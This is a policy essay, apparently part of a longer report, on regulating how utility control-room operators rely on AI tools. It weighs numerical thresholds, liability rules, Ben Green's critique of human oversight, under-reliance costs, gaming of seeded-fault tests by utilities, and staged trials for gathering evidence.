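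It helps to separate the quantity a standard measures from the threshold it sets. The share of wrong outputs that operators follow means the same thing for a neural network as for a language model, although engineers may find it harder to decide which of a language model's summaries are wrong. A regulator can keep the quantity in the rule and revise the threshold every two years. It can also avoid some of the difficulty of deciding what is "safe enough" by comparing a company with its own past, as the illustrative standard does for forecasting skill, but this doesn't show whether the company's past performance was good enough.

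Grid regulation offers a precedent for moving from voluntary duties to numerical requirements. North American reliability standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, which began with lines sagging into overgrown trees. The task force investigating the blackout recommended making the standards mandatory, Congress did so in 2005, and NERC's later standards set minimum distances between major lines and vegetation. This precedent supports numerical requirements for records and recovery times more strongly than for reliance, because an inspector can measure the distance between a line and a tree directly, whereas an over-reliance rate is an estimate from a simulator.

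General principles do not prevent empty compliance either. Debes warns that the EU AI Act, whose oversight duty has no threshold, could lead to "compliance theater". Under a general duty, companies can write policies and hold training courses without changing what happens on shift.

### Rules about outcomes

Another view is that the regulator should penalize companies for blackouts and let them decide how to prevent them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when this works well. A company often knows more than the regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them, so if it has to pay for the harm it causes, it will choose better precautions than a regulator could prescribe. A utility might find that an automatic block on hospital circuits prevents more harm than any amount of operator testing. Penalties for blackouts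 would let it spend its money on the block, and would also cover failures that nobody thought to test for.

Shavell also identifies conditions in which liability works badly, and two are common in infrastructure. The company may be unable to pay for all the harm, or it may escape a lawsuit. The tenant in the Strauss case could not recover anything from Con Edison. If a utility has kept no record of what its tool showed, the people it harmed may also be unable to prove what went wrong. The European Commission proposed a directive to adjust court procedure to such problems of evidence, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

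The regulator also has little evidence to judge by when events are rare. Suppose over-reliance causes a major blackout at a company once in 50 years on average. The company has an 82% chance of avoiding one in any ten years. If it abolishes its checks and doubles the risk, that chance is still about 66%, so the regulator can infer very little about the company's policy from ten years without a blackout. Seeded-fault tests and near misses provide evidence much sooner. They should supplement penalties for outcomes, because a company with excellent test results can still cause a blackout in some other way.

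### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, questions whether people can perform the checks at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that, as far as the evidence suggests, people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. He doubts that training or a required override rate would solve the problem. The random rejecter in the first section turned down one output in ten, which would meet a required rate of 10%, but made more mistakes than anyone else.

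This is a serious objection to any infrastructure standard that centres on the operator. A certificate for passing a seeded-fault test could reassure the public about a tool that nobody can really supervise in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to do it. Lack of time is one cause. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

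Green's examples come from areas such as courts and welfare. In control rooms, a tool's output can be easier to check, but operators may have less time to check it. A grid operator can compare a forecast flow with a meter, whereas a judge who receives a risk score cannot measure whether the defendant will reoffend. But the operator may have ten minutes to shed load, while a judge can postpone a hearing.

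His remedy would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. A seeded-fault test could supply the evidence of effective oversight, provided that a failed test can lead to a finding that the tool needs an automatic safeguard or should not be used. A standard that responded to every failure with more training would repeat the mistake he describes. The illustrative standard falls short of his proposal because it has no public review. New York's twice-yearly reports could be a starting point for that review if the commission published them, though utilities will want to keep details of critical systems confidential.

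### Under-reliance and small utilities

Operators who know that examiners will plant errors may start to reject good advice. This is a real concern because Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues found that people who override reliable tools often do worse than the tool alone. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 10,000 decisions. After testing begins, the over-reliance rate falls from 55% to 20%, but the under-reliance rate rises from 5% to 8%. Operators then catch 35 more errors but wrongly reject 297 more correct outputs. The harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

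| Cost of a missed error | Saved by catching 35 more | Cost of 297 wrongful rejections at $10,000 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $17.5 million | $2.97 million | Gain of $14.5 million |
| $85,000 | $2.98 million | $2.97 million | About even |
| $20,000 | $0.7 million | $2.97 million | Loss of $2.3 million |

Strict testing therefore makes sense for decisions with severe consequences but could do more harm than good for small transformers. A limit on under-reliance in the simulator reduces the risk but does not remove it, since operators may reject more advice on shift than in the test. The company should monitor its live override rate after testing begins and investigate any increase.

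Cost is a separate objection, which small companies have used successfully against other rules. In 2023, two associations of US water utilities joined three states in challenging a federal requirement to cover cybersecurity in routine inspections of water systems. They objected partly to the burden on small systems, and the US Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the requirement that October.

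A small company could not easily run the illustrative tests alone. The 600 decisions are manageable, since at two minutes each they take 20 hours, or five hours for each of four operators. Preparation takes much longer. If an engineer needs four hours to write and check each seeded fault, 60 faults take 240 hours. Companies with similar equipment could share a library of faults and a simulator, and suppliers could include both with their tools. The rule should depend on the harm a decision could do as well as the size of the company, because a small water company can still poison a town. Published figures for the cost of such a programme are hard to find, so it is not clear how much sharing would reduce the burden.

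Sharing would need an organiser. Riley's *EPRI unveils AI-Power Exchange for high-level stakeholders* describes a forum that EPRI launched on 3 November 2026 for regulators, laboratories and other public-benefit organisations. Its co-chair Howard Gugel, who leads regulatory oversight at NERC, named workforce capability, governance and operational risk among the issues that AI raises, and said he looked forward to work on "appropriate controls". The forum could develop common tests, but only invited senior leaders can join, so small utilities may have little say in them.

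### Gaming and unforeseen failures

People who face a target sometimes improve the figures instead of the service. The UK government required English ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services recorded a suspiciously large number of responses just inside the limit. Reported response times improved, but it was hard to tell how much of the improvement was real.

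A utility could game a reliance test by planting obvious errors, passing the answers between shifts, or ruling afterwards that a fault was impossible to catch. It could also reclassify a tool that recommends as one that merely informs, to escape the standard. Several precautions would make this harder:

- Someone outside the company writes the faults and decides before the test which ones operators could catch.
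- Crews at other companies try the same faults, because a fault that everybody catches is too easy.
- The auditor uses live records to check whether operators copy the figures of a tool that supposedly only informs.
- The company does not use individual scores to dismiss or promote operators, which gives them less reason to share answers.

These precautions cost money and will not stop all gaming. Publishing the actual rates as well as the pass or fail result would at least let a regulator see whether the rates cluster suspiciously just inside the threshold.

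Unforeseen failures are harder to test for, because engineers can only plant errors they have thought of. The recovery drill is more useful, since a crew that notices the tool has failed and can run the grid without it is protected whatever caused the failure. Replaying past storms also tests combinations of problems that no examiner invented. Neither test can show that operators would catch a new kind of error in output that looks normal, so a good result should never be a reason to remove an automatic safeguard.

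### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Most of these disagreements are partly about facts. Green has stated what he would require, which is proof that the oversight works and public approval. For the other views, the following results would be a fair test:

| View | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some duties need numbers | Serious near misses fall after thresholds begin | Test scores improve but near misses do not fall |
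| General principles are enough | Companies with only a general duty catch as many seeded faults as companies with a threshold | They catch far fewer |
| Rules about outcomes are enough | Companies that would lose most from a blackout keep their checks without any rule on reliance | They cut checks that would be worthwhile for the public |
| Human oversight cannot carry the load | Trained crews with good displays and enough time still miss most planted errors | They catch most of them, in emergencies as well as on quiet days |
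| Strict tests do more harm than good | Wrongful rejections on shift rise and cost more than the extra errors caught would have | They stay level, or cost less |

A regulator could gather much of this evidence by introducing thresholds in stages. Suppose 20 companies measure and report reliance, and ten, chosen at random, must also meet thresholds from the start. If each company has about ten serious near misses a year, each group would have about 100. A fall to 70 in the group with thresholds would be unlikely to happen by chance if the near misses are independent, and a second year would make the result more convincing. Comparing blackouts instead would take decades. The auditors should count near misses from meter readings rather than staff reports, because a company that faces a threshold has a reason to report fewer.
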